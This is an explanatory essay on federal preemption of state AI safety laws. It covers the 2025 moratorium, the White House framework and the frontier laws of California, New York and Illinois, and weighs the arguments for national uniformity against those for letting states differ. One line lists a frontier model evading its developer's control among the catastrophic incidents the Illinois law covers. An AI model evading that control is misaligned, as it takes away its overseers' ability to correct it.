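# Federal preemption of state AI safety laws and the legitimacy of differing state rules

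## What preemption means and which state AI laws are in dispute

Preemption occurs when valid federal law displaces state law. Congress and the states can often regulate the same conduct, and preemption determines which rules a company must follow when federal and state rules conflict. The doctrine has been central to American policy on artificial intelligence since 2025. California, New York and Illinois have enacted safety laws for the companies that build the most advanced AI models, but Congress has not. President Donald Trump's administration and some members of Congress want a single national rule to replace the state laws, and one proposal would have suspended those laws without replacing them.

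### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause, the second clause of Article VI of the Constitution, which makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to follow them even when state law conflicts. The Articles of Confederation, which preceded the Constitution, had no such clause. According to the Constitution Annotated's *Article VI* (2022), federal statutes did not bind state courts until the states passed laws to carry them out, and after the peace treaty of 1783 it was unclear whether British creditors would recover their pre-war debts in states whose laws stood in the way. Delegates to the convention of 1787 considered giving Congress a veto over state laws but settled on an instruction to judges, which still shapes how preemption works. Congress passes its own law rather than repealing the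 state's, someone, usually a regulated company or the federal government, argues in court that the state law must yield, and a judge compares the two.

*Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer from Congress's research service, divides preemption into express and implied forms, and implied preemption into field and conflict preemption. In express preemption, Congress explicitly overrides state law in the text of a statute. For instance, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states from enforcing laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier", and the Supreme Court relied on that clause to stop a state from enforcing guidelines on the content and format of fare advertising.

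Field preemption does not require an express preemption clause. Judges infer that Congress left the states no room to regulate a whole subject, either because federal regulation of it is so extensive or because the federal interest in it is dominant. A state rule on that subject is then preempted even if it fully agrees with federal law. In 2012, for example, the Supreme Court held that Arizona could not make it a state crime for foreign nationals to break the federal rule on carrying registration papers.

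Conflict preemption applies when a particular state rule clashes with a particular federal one. The Supreme Court has given the example of a federal law that forbids selling avocados with more than 7 percent oil and a state law that forbids selling those with less than 8 percent. No grower could lawfully sell avocados in that state, so the state law would fall. Courts also find a conflict where a company could obey both laws but the state's would hinder what Congress set out to achieve. Massachusetts lost such a case in 2000 over its restrictions on buying from companies that did business with Burma. Congress had imposed its own sanctions, and the Court thought the state's extra pressure upset a measured federal policy, even though the state argued that it shared the federal government's goals.

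AI proposals in Congress have relied on express preemption clauses, and how much state law such a clause displaces depends heavily on its wording. A ban on state laws "related to" a subject displaces the most. The Supreme Court reads "covering" more narrowly. Under the railroad safety statute, a federal regulation displaces a state's only if it largely takes in the same subject. Federal speed limits for trains therefore blocked a claim that a train had gone too fast, but federal rules on grade crossings did not block a claim about inadequate warning devices. A clause against requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones displaces state rules that go further. The Court ruled against California's slaughterhouse rules in 2012 for that reason, even though slaughterhouses could have obeyed both the state rules and the federal meat inspection rules.

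The law on when courts will find preemption is less settled than these categories suggest. In the 1940s, having just accepted a much larger federal role in the economy, the Supreme Court adopted a presumption that federal law does not displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety unless Congress clearly meant it to. The Court has applied this presumption only occasionally. In 2016 it suggested that the presumption does not apply when a statute contains an express preemption clause. Several federal appeals courts have since taken that view, and at least one has not. Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch would narrow preemption by abandoning the part of conflict preemption that rests on Congress's broad purposes, though theirs was a minority position when Adkins and colleagues wrote.

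### Floors, ceilings and exceptions

A federal rule can displace only weaker state rules, or any state rules that differ from it. Floor preemption sets a minimum, so states may demand more of a company but not less. ChangeLab Solutions, a nonprofit that works on public health law, gives the Clean Water Act as an example. The Act displaces state pollution standards weaker than the federal one but lets states adopt stronger ones, as they have done. Ceiling preemption bars states from requiring anything more or different. Under federal auto safety law, for example, once a federal standard governs some aspect of a car's performance, a state may keep its own standard on that aspect only if it is identical to the federal one.

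Suppose Congress required every large AI developer to publish a safety plan and did nothing else. Illinois could still make developers hire outside auditors, as its 2026 law will from 2028, if the federal rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling.

Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, argues that a ceiling is not simply the reverse of a floor. With a floor, state regulators, legislatures and courts can add to the federal rule when it proves weak or out of date. A ceiling is what he calls a "unitary federal choice", in which one institution decides and no state may decide otherwise. He acknowledges that free-market advocates favor ceilings for this finality, because manufacturers can plan around it.

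Both kinds assume that a federal rule exists. *Null Preemption* (Nash, 2010) named the remaining possibility, in which the federal government displaces state law without setting its own standard. The Airline Deregulation Act comes close, since Congress largely deregulated domestic air travel and kept the states from regulating it themselves. Under the Constitution, Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state governments, so the Supreme Court requires a preemption clause to operate on private parties. The Court reads the airline clause, which looks like a command to the states, as giving airlines a federal right to do business subject only to federal constraints. A ban on state AI laws with no federal standard would presumably need a similar reading, as a right that Congress gives developers.

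Congress often softens a preemptive statute with a savings clause, a provision listing the state laws that the statute leaves in force. Some savings clauses protect whole categories of state regulation. Others provide that a company that obeys the federal rule can still be liable under state law. Neither kind fully protects state law from preemption. The auto safety statute, for example, had a savings clause that preserved liability under common law, the law that judges develop case by case. In 2000 the Supreme Court accepted, partly because of this clause, that the statute's express ceiling did not bar a lawsuit against Honda over a car with no driver's-side airbag. But the Court still ruled for Honda, because federal regulators had wanted carmakers to choose among a mix of restraints and a state-law duty to install airbags would have removed that choice. Legislators who want some state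 AI laws to survive a federal act therefore have to consider implied conflict as well as the wording of the savings clause.

Time limits are another way to soften preemption. A sunset is a date on which a provision expires unless Congress renews it. When a preemption clause expires, the states can legislate on the subject again. A short sunset therefore makes preemption more like a pause than a lasting transfer of authority, but it leaves companies unsure what rules they will face afterward. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) reports that the first version of a 2025 moratorium would have lasted ten years and a later compromise five, while a House draft of June 2026 has a three-year sunset.

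### The state laws in dispute

The main laws in dispute cover frontier models, which they define as general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed the first, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), on September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. It took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December (CSIS, *Toward a Federal Framework*, 2026). The third law is Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its requirements to publish a safety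 framework and hire an independent auditor begin a year later (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

All three laws apply to the companies that train frontier models, not to the businesses and people who use them. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, which in Illinois means those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The laws mainly require disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, publish information about each new model, and report serious safety incidents to the state.

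The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that one chamber passed to the other, defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only certain kinds of incident, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological or nuclear weapon or evading its developer's control. It excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere.

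State legislatures have considered many other AI bills, most of which have little to do with catastrophe. An August 2024 Illinois law exposes employers to civil rights claims if the AI tools they use in hiring have a discriminatory effect, and requires them to tell employees about the tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pritzker Signs AI Hiring Bias, Digital Replica Bills Into Law* (2024). In California, Newsom signed or vetoed more than a dozen AI bills besides SB 53 in the fall of 2025. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), their subjects include companion chatbots, automated decisions, algorithmic pricing and deepfakes (convincing AI-made images or recordings of real people).

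Whether a preemption proposal affects these other laws depends on its breadth. The 2025 moratorium would have affected many of them, since it covered state rules that limited or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The House draft of June 2026 covers only laws that specifically regulate the development of an AI model, mainly the three frontier laws. Some laws could still be hard to classify. Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a chatbot law, which would probably survive the draft if it governs how a company offers a chatbot to the public. But if the company could comply only by changing how it trains or tests the model before release, a court might treat it as a law on development. A proposal's breadth also affects which arguments apply to it. A good case for one national rule on bioweapon risk does not by itself show that Congress should override a state's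 hiring law, and concern about losing deepfake protections is not a reason to oppose a bill that leaves them in place.

### The dispute since 2025

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light-touch national law that would preempt the states. The states kept legislating. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in mid-June that they were regulating AI more, six months after the president had warned them not to. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican,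 and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their three-year draft, the Great American AI Act, on June 4. Another House bill followed in July. After the November midterm elections, Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think the result could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that any AI bill from the new Congress will have to survive Trump's veto. By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law displacing the three frontier statutes.

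The dispute over these laws mixes two separate questions, who has the legal power to decide and who should decide. The first depends on what the Constitution already forbids states to do, how far a president or federal agency can go without Congress, and how courts would read any preemption clause Congress enacts. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, holds that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Statutes and precedents don't settle the second question. Defenders of broad preemption usually appeal to uniform rules and the expertise of federal agencies, as Adkins and colleagues observe, while opponents appeal to experimentation and to governments closer to the voters. Someone could think that Congress has the power to impose a ceiling on state AI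 safety laws but would be foolish to use it, or want a single national rule but deny that an executive order can supply it.

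## The case for one national rule

The White House, Senator Ted Cruz and much of the technology industry think Congress should take the regulation of AI development away from the states. Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, led the Senate's 2025 attempt to suspend state AI laws. Representative Jay Obernolte made a similar case in the House, then turned in 2026 to a bipartisan bill that would impose federal duties. Supporters give four main reasons. Some support a national law with substantive requirements, while others are arguments against strict rules from any government.

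### Four arguments for uniformity

Obernolte's best-known argument is that a patchwork of state laws hurts small firms. Complying with a law takes lawyers and paperwork, and much of that cost is the same for a company of five people as for one of fifty thousand. Each state that writes a different law adds to it. Large companies can pay costs that startups often cannot, so the patchwork protects the companies that already dominate the market, and a single rule would help their challengers. According to Route Fifty's *Lawmaker warns of 'patchwork' state AI laws* (2025), Obernolte told a conference that Google has "buildings full of lawyers" and that the people who can't cope are "two people in a garage trying to start the next Google". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told senators in September 2025 that differing state laws give "more power" to the big companies, according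 to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025).

This argument fits state laws on hiring tools or chatbots better than it fits the frontier laws, because large developers, not tiny startups, train frontier models. Large developers complain about the patchwork too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Cruz that it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 sets of regulation (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). His complaint is about conflicting duties rather than barriers to entry, and its strength depends on how much the state laws differ.

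The second argument is that AI development is national by nature. A company trains a model once and offers it in every state, so a state that regulates the training regulates it for everyone. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025) that "AI doesn't understand state borders." The most capable models also matter for cyberattacks and weapons, and defense against foreign threats is a federal job. Supporters conclude that the power to regulate development belongs in Washington. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier bases this view on history. In *Kevin Frazier Testimony*, his statement to a House committee, he cites Alexander Hamilton's and James Madison's essays defending the new Constitution. In an essay for the Yale Journal on Regulation, he recalls their worry that "different regulations of the different States" on matters such as currency would weaken the national economy.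 He counts frontier models among the emergencies, like wars and epidemics, for which the founders wanted a capable central government.

The federal government has tools that no state has. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. But Frazier's argument is about who should hold the power, and a government can hold a power without using it. If frontier models threaten national security, a long period with no binding rules from anyone becomes harder to defend.

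President Trump has relied most on rivalry with China. In a November 2025 post reproduced in Quinlan (2025), *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, he demanded "one Federal Standard" and warned that otherwise "China will easily catch us in the AI race." In *We Must Do Both*, remarks published by his Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz said the lead matters because AI would reflect the winning nation's values, and that if China won, the technology would serve "global surveillance and control". The argument is that the two countries are in a close race with very high stakes, and state rules slow American developers but not Chinese ones, so even a modest delay does more harm than those rules prevent.

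The argument depends mostly on the claim about delay. Supporters would need to show that the disclosure duties in the frontier laws delay training or release enough to matter. The argument also applies to burdensome federal rules, since a strict act of Congress would slow American companies as much as a strict California law. This helps explain why the White House wants the national standard to be light as well as uniform.

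The last argument is about self-government. A company that sells one product nationwide may find it cheaper to follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere than to build separate versions. People in Ohio then live under rules written by California's legislature, which they can't vote for. They can vote for Congress, so Congress should make the rules that affect them. *Don't Let California Write America's AI Laws*, an opinion piece in The American Spectator, warns that without a moratorium any one state could set "a de facto national standard", and that federal negotiations would then become nearly impossible.

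How far state AI laws bind outsiders is disputed. The complaint that they do is weakest where a law only requires disclosure, since publishing a safety framework need not change the model that someone in Ohio uses. The complaint also supports having a national rule more than it supports having none. Under a moratorium, Californians would lose the rule their legislature chose and Ohioans would gain none. Both would at least have representatives in Congress when it decided to have no rule for now.

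### The 2025 moratorium

The 2025 moratorium was the boldest attempt to act on these arguments. It began in the House Energy and Commerce Committee as part of the budget bill that contained Trump's tax cuts. Obernolte, who sits on the committee, later called it "a messaging amendment" that its backers never expected to leave the committee, according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a 'long-term solution,' lawmaker says* (2026). He was "flabbergasted" when it got through the House. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

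The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1* would have barred state and local governments for ten years after enactment from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. Because the ban was on enforcement, it would have applied to existing laws as well as new ones.

The moratorium's definitions were broad. An AI system was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that worked "in whole or in part" by using AI. An automated decision system was any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics that issued a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making". That would include a formula that ranks job applicants or prospective tenants by ordinary statistics, even if it did not involve AI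 in the usual sense. The moratorium therefore went far beyond AI development, the area where the security argument is strongest.

The House exempted two kinds of state law. The first was any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty, which the drafters added to the exemptions shortly before the vote. The second was any law that met three conditions. Its main purpose and effect had to be to remove legal obstacles to AI or to streamline procedures such as permitting. It could not impose design, documentation, liability or similar requirements on AI unless federal law imposed them, or a general law applied them equally to comparable systems without AI. Any fee had to be reasonable and based on cost. Read literally, these conditions did little to preserve ordinary consumer protection laws, since no legislature passes one mainly to promote AI. A state could have argued that such a law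 does not regulate AI models at all, and a court would have had to decide. A state could not have made a comparable argument for a law like California's SB 53, which singles out AI developers.

The Senate majority can pass a budget bill with 50 votes rather than the usual 60, but the Byrd Rule requires every provision to bear directly on the budget. The Texas Tribune (2025) explains that Cruz therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. His first text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025), would have let the Commerce Department take back a state's grants from a $42.45 billion broadband program if the state did not comply. The text also added $500 million to the program. Cruz then revised it, and his committee insisted that the pause was voluntary and would bind only states that took a share of the new $500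 million. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that a loophole still put the whole program at risk.

The tie to broadband satisfied the Senate's parliamentarian, who rules on such questions, but Cruz lost support because of it. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) describes how opponents quickly spread the warning about the full $42 billion. Rural broadband matters to Republican states, some of which had AI laws. Texas had just enacted a broad one, and The Texas Tribune judged that the law would probably have jeopardized the state's share of the new money.

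In the last days of June, Cruz negotiated with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect child safety laws and her state's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of a performer's voice. They agreed to cut the pause from ten years to five and to exempt such laws, but only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Arnold and Bullock (2025) pointed out in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary published within hours of the new text, that the ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI. Its burden on AI is therefore disproportionate nearly by definition, so the exemption probably failed to protect it. Arnold and Bullock also expected companies to sue over the phrase whenever a state tried to enforce an exempted law.

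Blackburn withdrew from the deal on June 30 and joined Cantwell in an amendment to delete the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 after 4 a.m. on July 1. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the wider budget bill, voted to keep the moratorium.

Cruz was less isolated than the margin suggests. He voted for deletion himself after the deal collapsed, and he said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and opposed the moratorium, also thought it might have survived only hours earlier. The opponents still included state legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, led the governors. Many of these opponents wanted light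 regulation of AI but objected to losing the power to decide for their own states. On the Senate floor, Blackburn gave the more practical reason that Congress had failed for years to pass laws on online privacy and deepfakes while the states had acted.

### The defense bill and the White House recommendations

House Republican leaders tried again that November. Steve Scalise, the majority leader, said they were looking for a way to put a ban on enforcing state AI laws into the annual defense authorization bill, which often carries unrelated measures. Trump endorsed the idea the next day, in the post about China. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called it "a poison pill". Quinlan reported that the leaders had not yet released any text, and an analyst at the Institute for Law & AI thought the effort was unlikely to succeed. It failed, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases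 AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026). In his December executive order against state AI laws, Trump also told officials to draft a proposal for Congress.

On March 20, 2026, the White House published its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a short set of recommendations rather than a bill. In it, the White House asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and to adopt "a minimally burdensome national standard". It says states should not regulate AI development at all, because development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. It also says states should not unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it, or penalize developers when a third party breaks the law with their models.

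The White House would leave states more power than the House moratorium would have. States could still enforce general laws against AI developers and users, including laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. They could also use zoning to control where companies put data centers and other AI infrastructure, and set rules for their own governments' use of AI, for instance in policing and schools. The frontier laws regulate development directly, so none of these exceptions would cover them.

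Its recommendations for federal rules are fairly specific about children but less so about frontier models. Congress would require age checks on AI services that minors are likely to use, along with features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. For frontier models, the recommendations call only for national security agencies to have the expertise to understand what the models can do and to plan for the dangers, in consultation with developers. They do not call for Congress to make developers publish safety frameworks, report incidents or submit to audits, and they oppose any new federal body to write AI rules. That summer, Jung (2026) concluded in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption would need a bipartisan bargain even with the president, Congress and the courts all involved.

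### What would remain without state rules

Opponents mainly object that these proposals would remove state rules and put little or nothing in their place. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that when Congress has preempted state law, it has typically supplied a substantive federal rule instead. Obernolte conceded the principle in February 2025, before the moratorium existed, saying, "We can't preempt something with nothing." A year later he said that the moratorium was never meant as a long-term solution, and that Congress should pass preemption and federal regulation "in the same piece of legislation". He still held that the federal government needed to "go first" and define which subjects belonged to the states.

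Supporters reply that AI companies are still subject to other laws when there are no AI-specific rules. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defends the deal with Blackburn by listing what would have continued to apply, including state laws on deceptive practices and civil rights, powers to recall products, and lawsuits under common law. If a chatbot defrauds someone or a hiring tool discriminates, existing law already provides a remedy. On this view, a moratorium mostly removes duplicate or speculative regulation.

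The reply is persuasive on fraud and discrimination if the exemption protects general law, though the "undue or disproportionate burden" test put that in doubt. It is much weaker on catastrophic risk. General law mostly applies after someone has been harmed. Under it, states have no regular way to learn that a developer has found a dangerous capability or had a serious incident, and a lawsuit is a poor remedy when a disaster's damages exceed everything the company owns. The March recommendations would weaken even that remedy, because the White House does not want states to penalize developers for third parties' crimes. Those third parties would include people who use a model to help build a weapon, which is one of the risks the frontier laws address.

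Supporters also argue that early rules do lasting damage, because legislators have to guess at a new technology's dangers and a bad guess is hard to undo once companies have built their products around it. They add that voters never see the products that a bad rule kept from being developed. Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, told a House committee that AI could be "born free", as the internet largely was, or "born inside a regulatory cage", and he proposed a moratorium as a "learning period". Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute defended the 2025 version of the moratorium as a choice to put "getting regulation right over getting it fast". Cruz's office reprinted his statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*.

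The strength of this argument depends on how quickly serious dangers arrive. A ten-year pause that began in July 2025 would have lasted until 2035. In April 2026, less than a year into that period, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. That single model brought an administration firmly opposed to early regulation close to imposing it. CSIS reports that the White House briefly considered requiring government review of the most capable models before release. In June it settled for a voluntary arrangement, alongside testing agreements between a federal center and five leading developers.

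The precedent Cruz cites also raises doubt about how temporary a learning period would be. At a May 2025 hearing, he praised Congress for enacting what he described as a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes in 1998 so that state laws would not "balkanize" online commerce (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript Sam Altman testifies at US Senate hearing on AI competitiveness*). The original moratorium ran for three years, not ten, but Congress kept extending it and made it permanent in 2016.

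## The case for letting states differ

People who want states to keep their own AI laws draw on a long American argument for dividing lawmaking power. Some value differing laws because other governments can learn from them. Others would protect the states' power to differ even when a particular law is bad, because they distrust a country in which only one government can act. State officials tend to make more practical arguments, citing the harms their residents report and Congress's failure to legislate.

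### States as laboratories

The most quoted statement of the federalist case comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in a 1932 U.S. Supreme Court case. Oklahoma required a license to make and sell ice, and the New State Ice Company, which had one, sued to stop a man named Liebmann from going into the business in Oklahoma City without one. The Court sided with Liebmann, holding that a state cannot save a law that infringes constitutional liberty by calling it an experiment. Brandeis wrote that one "courageous State" could "serve as a laboratory" if its citizens wanted, trying out new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". According to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann*, the Court never overruled the decision, but later rulings that gave legislatures broad power over the economy have effectively replaced it.

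Brandeis was defending Oklahoma against judges, not Congress. His dissent gives Congress a reason to leave the states alone but doesn't require it to do so.

This reasoning applies fairly easily to AI. Nobody yet knows whether outside audits make frontier models safer, and Illinois will require them from 2028. If the auditors find serious problems that developers missed, other states can copy the requirement. If the audits produce only expensive paperwork, Illinois can repeal it, much as Colorado rewrote its own AI law. Brandeis's condition that a state's experiment not put the rest of the country at risk is harder to meet, because a developer that sells one model nationwide cannot confine the cost of an audit to Illinois.

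A related argument is that voters in different states want different things. Suppose 70 of every 100 voters in one state want mandatory audits and 30 oppose them, while in another state of the same size the numbers are reversed. A single rule for both states, whether or not it requires audits, leaves 100 of every 200 voters under a policy they oppose. Separate rules leave 60. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the standard reasons for federalism, along with local officials' better knowledge of local conditions. It also gives the usual exception that effects on outsiders can justify moving a decision to a higher level of government. The argument is therefore stronger for a state rule on how landlords screen tenants than for one on how a company trains a model for customers in all fifty states.

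### Dissent in the form of law

In *Dissenting by deciding* (2005), the legal scholar Heather Gerken writes that a political minority usually seems to have two choices. It can moderate its position to bargain for a share in the majority's decision, or it can state its full position and take no part in governing. Gerken adds a third choice, which exists wherever a country divides decisions among many bodies. People who are a minority nationally may be a majority in a city, in a state or on a jury, where they can put their view into effect.

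Gerken's main example is San Francisco, which married gay and lesbian couples for several weeks until a court stopped it. Editorials and judicial dissents had already argued for the same principle, but the city put it into practice where people could see it. Gerken applies the idea to conservative causes too. A school board that requires the teaching of creationism is dissenting in the same way.

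Since 2025, supporters of binding safety rules for frontier models have been unable to get a federal statute but able to win votes in the legislatures of California, New York and Illinois. California's SB 53, the milder successor to the vetoed SB 1047, has already made large developers publish safety frameworks. Members of Congress who once had only predictions about such documents can now read them, check whether the frameworks contain anything useful about a model's dangers, and ask a company how much its framework cost to write.

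Gerken argues that the country gains from this kind of dissent, but her argument does not make a state's decision final. In the Harvard Law School interview *Professor Heather Gerken says it can*, she distinguishes such dissent from civil disobedience because the dissenters are lawfully using a power that the majority gave them. In most cases, the majority can withhold that power or overrule the result. She also accepts that dissenters may go too far in the majority's eyes and provoke a backlash, as some people thought San Francisco did. The campaign for preemption could be read as such a backlash, although the Senate's 99 to 1 vote suggests that it lacked majority support in 2025.

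*Uncooperative Federalism* (Bulman-Pozen and Gerken, 2009) extends the idea to states that carry out federal programs. The federal government depends on state officials to run much of what it enacts, which gives those officials leverage. Wisconsin and Michigan used their role in running federal welfare programs to show that moving recipients into work was feasible, and they changed a national policy set by federal statute. Several states refused to help enforce parts of the Patriot Act, the security law that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. Their refusal mattered because the country had roughly ten times as many state and local police officers as federal ones, but Congress still renewed the act and made many of the disputed provisions permanent.

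States have no comparable leverage over frontier AI, because there is no federal safety program for them to run. They act on their own authority, and Bulman-Pozen and Gerken think the federal government can easily ignore a state that does so, especially when its policy has little effect elsewhere. The federal government has not ignored the frontier laws, presumably because they do affect other states. Critics complain about this reach across state lines, but it has also given the laws their influence on the national debate. If Congress did pass a safety statute, the reasoning in *Uncooperative Federalism* would favor giving states a role in it, perhaps receiving incident reports or bringing enforcement cases.

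Bulman-Pozen and Gerken work out how courts would handle preemption if they valued this sort of dissent above everything else. Courts would presume that state and federal rules can coexist, even outside the states' traditional powers over health and safety, and they would tolerate some conflict between the two. They would still strike down attempts to nullify federal law. One benefit would be candor, because a state that fears preemption has a strong incentive to pretend that its law has nothing to do with the federal one. When Illinois required extra training for workers at hazardous waste sites, it was hard to tell whether the state was challenging weak federal standards or separately trying to protect the public. The Supreme Court found the law preempted anyway.

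Bulman-Pozen and Gerken offer this as a thought experiment, not a complete theory of federalism. They concede that variation has drawbacks and that states can be parochial, and they say most of the evidence on whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks is not yet available.

### A counterweight to central power

The political theorist Jacob Levy doubts that arguments about experiments and choice describe real federations. In theories of competition between governments, people compare many small jurisdictions and move to the one whose policies suit them. Levy (2007), in *Federalism, Liberalism, and the Separation of Loyalties*, points out that real provinces are too few, too large and too rigid for this, and that many owe their existence to ethnic or cultural identity. He finds a better account in an older liberal tradition that includes Montesquieu, the *Federalist Papers*, Tocqueville and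 Lord Acton, in which the purpose of federalism is to offset the tendency of power to collect at the center. A province can do that only if it is big enough to matter, secure in its powers and able to hold its citizens' loyalty. The size, rigidity and cultural identity that make provinces poor competitors for residents therefore help them counter central power.

This reasoning protects a state's authority over AI whether or not the state's law is good. A governor who thinks SB 53 is foolish could still object to the federal government overriding it, and the Republican governors who opposed the 2025 moratorium were in something like this position. But the reasoning fits American states awkwardly. Levy illustrates the loyalty he has in mind with people's attachment to a province that has its own ethnic culture, and few people feel about Illinois as many Quebecers feel about Quebec. Alexander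 Hamilton expected Americans to give their state governments more "affection, esteem, and reverence" than the federal one, because they would see the states administering justice every day. National news and national parties have surely weakened that attachment since.

If California lost control over the development of AI models, it could still resist Washington on other issues. On this view, the House moratorium of 2025 was more serious because it was much broader. Levy does not claim that decentralizing power always makes people freer. In an earlier article, *Federalism and the Old and New Liberalisms* (2006), he calls the liberal argument for federalism contingent, based on approximations and on the balance of political power.

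### What state officials say about AI

State officials have relied less on theory. In May 2025, 40 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose the House moratorium. They objected to losing state laws on AI-made sexual images, deepfakes meant to mislead voters and the algorithms landlords use to set rents, with no federal laws to replace them. In June, 260 state legislators, also from both parties, wrote that AI would keep raising new problems over the following decade and that the moratorium would stop legislatures from responding. EPIC also supports the states, on both policy and legal grounds.

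Two claims run through these statements. States can act while Congress does not, and state officials answer to the residents who get hurt.

Since 2025, three states have enacted frontier safety laws and Congress has enacted none, which bears out the claim that states act faster. This argument would lose much of its force if Congress passed a serious law.

Accountability is a better argument for some AI laws than for others. A parent whose child has been harmed by a chatbot can complain to the state attorney general, who can investigate under state law and is elected in most states. The frontier laws deal with disasters that have not happened and whose victims could live anywhere, and California's attorney general has no electoral reason to worry about people in Ohio. Still, the frontier laws require developers to report serious safety incidents to state officials, which gives those officials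 information to act on before anyone is hurt.

### Whether states experiment enough

Brandeis did not consider who bears the risk of the experiment. Susan Rose-Ackerman argued in *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980) that politicians seeking reelection will try too few new policies. A policy's sponsor takes the blame if it fails, but every other state can copy it without that risk if it works, so each state has a reason to let another go first. States do copy each other's laws. Strumpf notes in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (2002) that ten states reproduced a 1931 California trade law word for word, including two serious typographical errors.

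Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, model the problem with two districts that each decide whether to run a trial of a new policy. The trial costs *k* and succeeds with probability *p*. A success is worth 1 and a failure is worth nothing. After seeing the results, either district may adopt the other's policy. A district with no neighbor runs the trial whenever *p* is greater than *k*.

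Now suppose both districts want the same kind of policy and one is already running a trial. A second trial helps only if the first fails and the second succeeds, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *p*). Each district gains that amount on average, so the second trial is worth 2*p*(1 − *p*) to the two together. If *p* is 0.5 and *k* is 0.3, the second district would give up 0.3 to gain 0.25, so it declines, even though the trial is worth 0.5 to the pair.

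The incentive to wait weakens as the districts' preferences move apart, because a neighbor's success is then less useful. Callander and Harstad find another kind of waste among districts that are more alike. To discourage free-riding, these districts choose policies that their neighbors will not want to copy, even if they like those policies less themselves. The more similar their preferences, the further apart they push their policies.

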